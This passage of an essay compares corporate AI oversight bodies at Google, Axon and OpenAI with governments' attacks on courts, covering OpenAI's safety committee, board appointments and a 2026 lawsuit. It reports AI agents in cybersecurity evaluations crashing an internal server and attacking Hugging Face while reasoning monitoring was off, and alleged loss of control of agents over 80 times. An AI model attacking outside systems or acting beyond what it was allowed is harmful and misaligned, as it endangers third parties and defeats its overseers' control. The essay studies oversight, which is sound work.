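Fried and Reiter describe the dispute over the territories as "double trouble", because investors lost money and the board still failed to stop the sales. They blame this on the board being too insulated from investors. The agreement of 2000 could also be blamed, because it gave the board a say over the brand but no power to stop the owner from selling part of the business. An AI company could transfer a disputed system more easily than Unilever transferred its ice-cream business, since it can copy a model in hours. A committee that can halt a release therefore also needs a say over licences and sales to other companies.

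### Google's council and Axon's board

Google announced an external advisory council on AI in spring 2019 and dissolved it about a week later, after employees and outside critics objected to two of its members. They were Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company. The case shows that a company can quickly dissolve an advisory body it created. Google was not retaliating for an unwelcome decision, since the council had not yet opposed anything the company wanted to do.

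Axon's ethics board lasted three years. In June 2022, without first consulting the board, the company announced a plan to put drones armed with Tasers in schools. Nine of the board's eleven members resigned, which effectively ended it, and Axon put the plan on hold within days. The members may have achieved more by resigning, which they could do only once, than they could have by staying. But the public was also criticising the plan, so it is hard to separate the two effects.

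Neither group was a veto body, since both could only give advice. Google and Axon could have ignored their advice without removing anyone.

### OpenAI's committee in 2025 and 2026

The Safety and Security Committee is stronger than either advisory board because it can halt a release. It had four members when O'Brien interviewed its chair, Zico Kolter, in November 2025, and the other three also sat on the company's board. Kolter said the committee could ask for a delay until the company met certain safety conditions. He would not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings were confidential.

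He answered the question six months later as a witness in *Musk v. Altman*. According to Not For Private Gain, he testified that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He added that it had often asked for more information before its final review, and that these requests had also delayed releases. Asked about resistance, he said there had been none.

This is the best public evidence that an oversight body inside an AI company has slowed anything down. But Kolter's published testimony omits which models the committee delayed, for how long and why. The delays may also date from before the restructuring of October 2025, in which case the attorneys general's conditions can't have caused them. OpenAI's lack of resistance could mean that it accepts the committee's authority, or that the delays were short and caused it little trouble. Even Venezuela's packed tribunal sometimes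 ruled against the government when little was at stake. There is no evidence that OpenAI's committee is captured in that way, but if the company was happy to accept the delays, its compliance doesn't show what it would do if it wanted to refuse.

#### Before the attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a harder test for the committee. Not For Private Gain reconstructs several decisions from OpenAI's own accounts. On 27 June the company's responders linked suspicious activity by its agents to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. The agents attacked Hugging Face the following weekend. OpenAI's software for monitoring its models' reasoning was not running on those evaluations.

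OpenAI's staff therefore had at least two clear chances to stop in the two weeks before the attack. The committee might have overruled them either time if it had known, though the company could have argued that an internal test was not a release. OpenAI has said the committee would oversee its investigation of the incident. By September the company had not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings, and Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026).

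If nobody told the committee, it needs staff and a right to immediate reports. Better reporting would not have helped if someone did tell the committee and it let the evaluations continue.

The staff shortage makes the first explanation more plausible. Kolter confirmed at the trial that the OpenAI Foundation had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier. The people it has publicly named work on grants and general operations. Also at the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain treats this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders do not think of the nonprofit as an overseer. That reading may be a little harsh, because the question was about safety research, which the nonprofit is not supposed to do, but Taylor's answer left out the nonprofit's most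 important power over the company.

#### New directors

Two bank chief executives, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both of OpenAI's boards in July 2026. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connects their appointments with OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public.

On 9 September OpenAI named Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who led its alignment work until 2021, as the second nonprofit-only director that the attorneys general had required. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would join the Safety and Security Committee and attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. It said that people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions" made its governance stronger.

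The *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile assessment of the company's first year under the conditions, says the Foundation did the bare minimum about six weeks before the deadline and suggests this was a public-relations move. It also points out that only two of the Foundation's eleven directors now sit outside the company's board.

The criticism of the numbers is fair, but Christiano is an odd choice for a company that wants an obedient committee. According to Сизов, he wrote when he joined that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of a catastrophic loss of control to an acceptable level. Because he has said this publicly, he could do a lot of damage by resigning in protest, which gives him some influence beyond his vote.

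His vote alone will not decide much. If the committee's other members are the same as in November 2025, it now has five members, three of whom also sit on the company's board. He and Kolter need one of those three to form a majority. The Foundation's full board can probably change the committee's membership, and they would need more support there because directors who sit on both boards outnumber them nine to two.

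OpenAI must also publish an annual report on its progress towards its mission. It had not published the first one by early September, when Not For Private Gain asked that the report explain what the committee knew before the attack, how often the committee had used its powers and what staff it had. The first anniversary of the restructuring was in late October.

#### The lawsuit of November 2026

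California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the defendants include the Foundation as well as the company, so the body that was supposed to oversee the company is being sued over the same conduct. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta blames an internal culture of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

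OpenAI rejects this account. Its spokesman told CBS News that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that the lawsuit singled it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The company had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments and quicker intervention (L.A. Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

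The state is relying on its laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, and wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, each defendant would owe about $200,000, far too little to influence a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count many more violations, but Poland's government put up with much larger fines for months to keep its Disciplinary Chamber. The injunctions Bonta is seeking are probably a greater threat, because they could change how OpenAI tests its models.

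### How the episodes compare with attacks on courts

Most of these episodes resemble something that governments have done to courts, but the resemblance is closer in some than in others.

| Episode | Closest court tactic | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Forcing members to resign, as in Venezuela in 2004 | Staff threatened to take the work to another company |
| Ben & Jerry's, 2022 | Taking a subject out of a court's jurisdiction | The owner sold the disputed business |
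| Ben & Jerry's, 2025 | Lowering judges' retirement age | No parliament had to vote |
| Google's council, 2019 | Abolishing a court | The council had not yet opposed the company |
| Axon's board, 2022 | None: the members left in protest, as an Argentine justice did in 1990 | The board could only advise |
| OpenAI's committee, 2026 | None shown | The committee depends on the company for information |

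The Venezuelan case is fairly similar to what happened at OpenAI in 2023. Two Venezuelan justices retired to avoid indefinite suspension, and OpenAI's directors left because staying might have led the employees to quit, so nobody had to dismiss either group. But OpenAI's employees needed only another employer to go to, rather than a new law like the one behind the Venezuelan government's threat.

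Employees can put pressure on a corporate board by leaving the company, a tactic with no real equivalent against courts. A government cannot move its country out of a constitutional court's jurisdiction, and if a few people emigrate or a company moves its headquarters, the court keeps its authority over everyone who stays. A corporate board has authority only over what the company owns and the people who choose to work there. Protecting board members from dismissal does not remove this pressure, because the board cannot order employees to stay. A public agency with power over every developer in the country would be much less exposed to it.

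None of these episodes involved adding seats, the best-known way to pack a court. OpenAI enlarged its nonprofit board in 2026, but nobody has shown that it did so to outvote the committee. The companies may not have needed to add seats, because they could dissolve an advisory board, sell a business or wait for directors to give in, all of which were quicker.

Four of the five bodies lost the dispute or ceased to exist, but five cases are too few to estimate how often such oversight fails. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 28% to 99%. They are not a random sample. People know about Google's council because it collapsed in public, while a board that quietly persuades a company to change its plans makes no news. Kolter's two delays became public only because Musk had sued OpenAI over something else.

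The five bodies also had very different powers. The two at OpenAI are not independent cases, because the people who took over after the first was defeated created the second. None of the five is known to have ordered a company to shut down an AI system that customers were already using.
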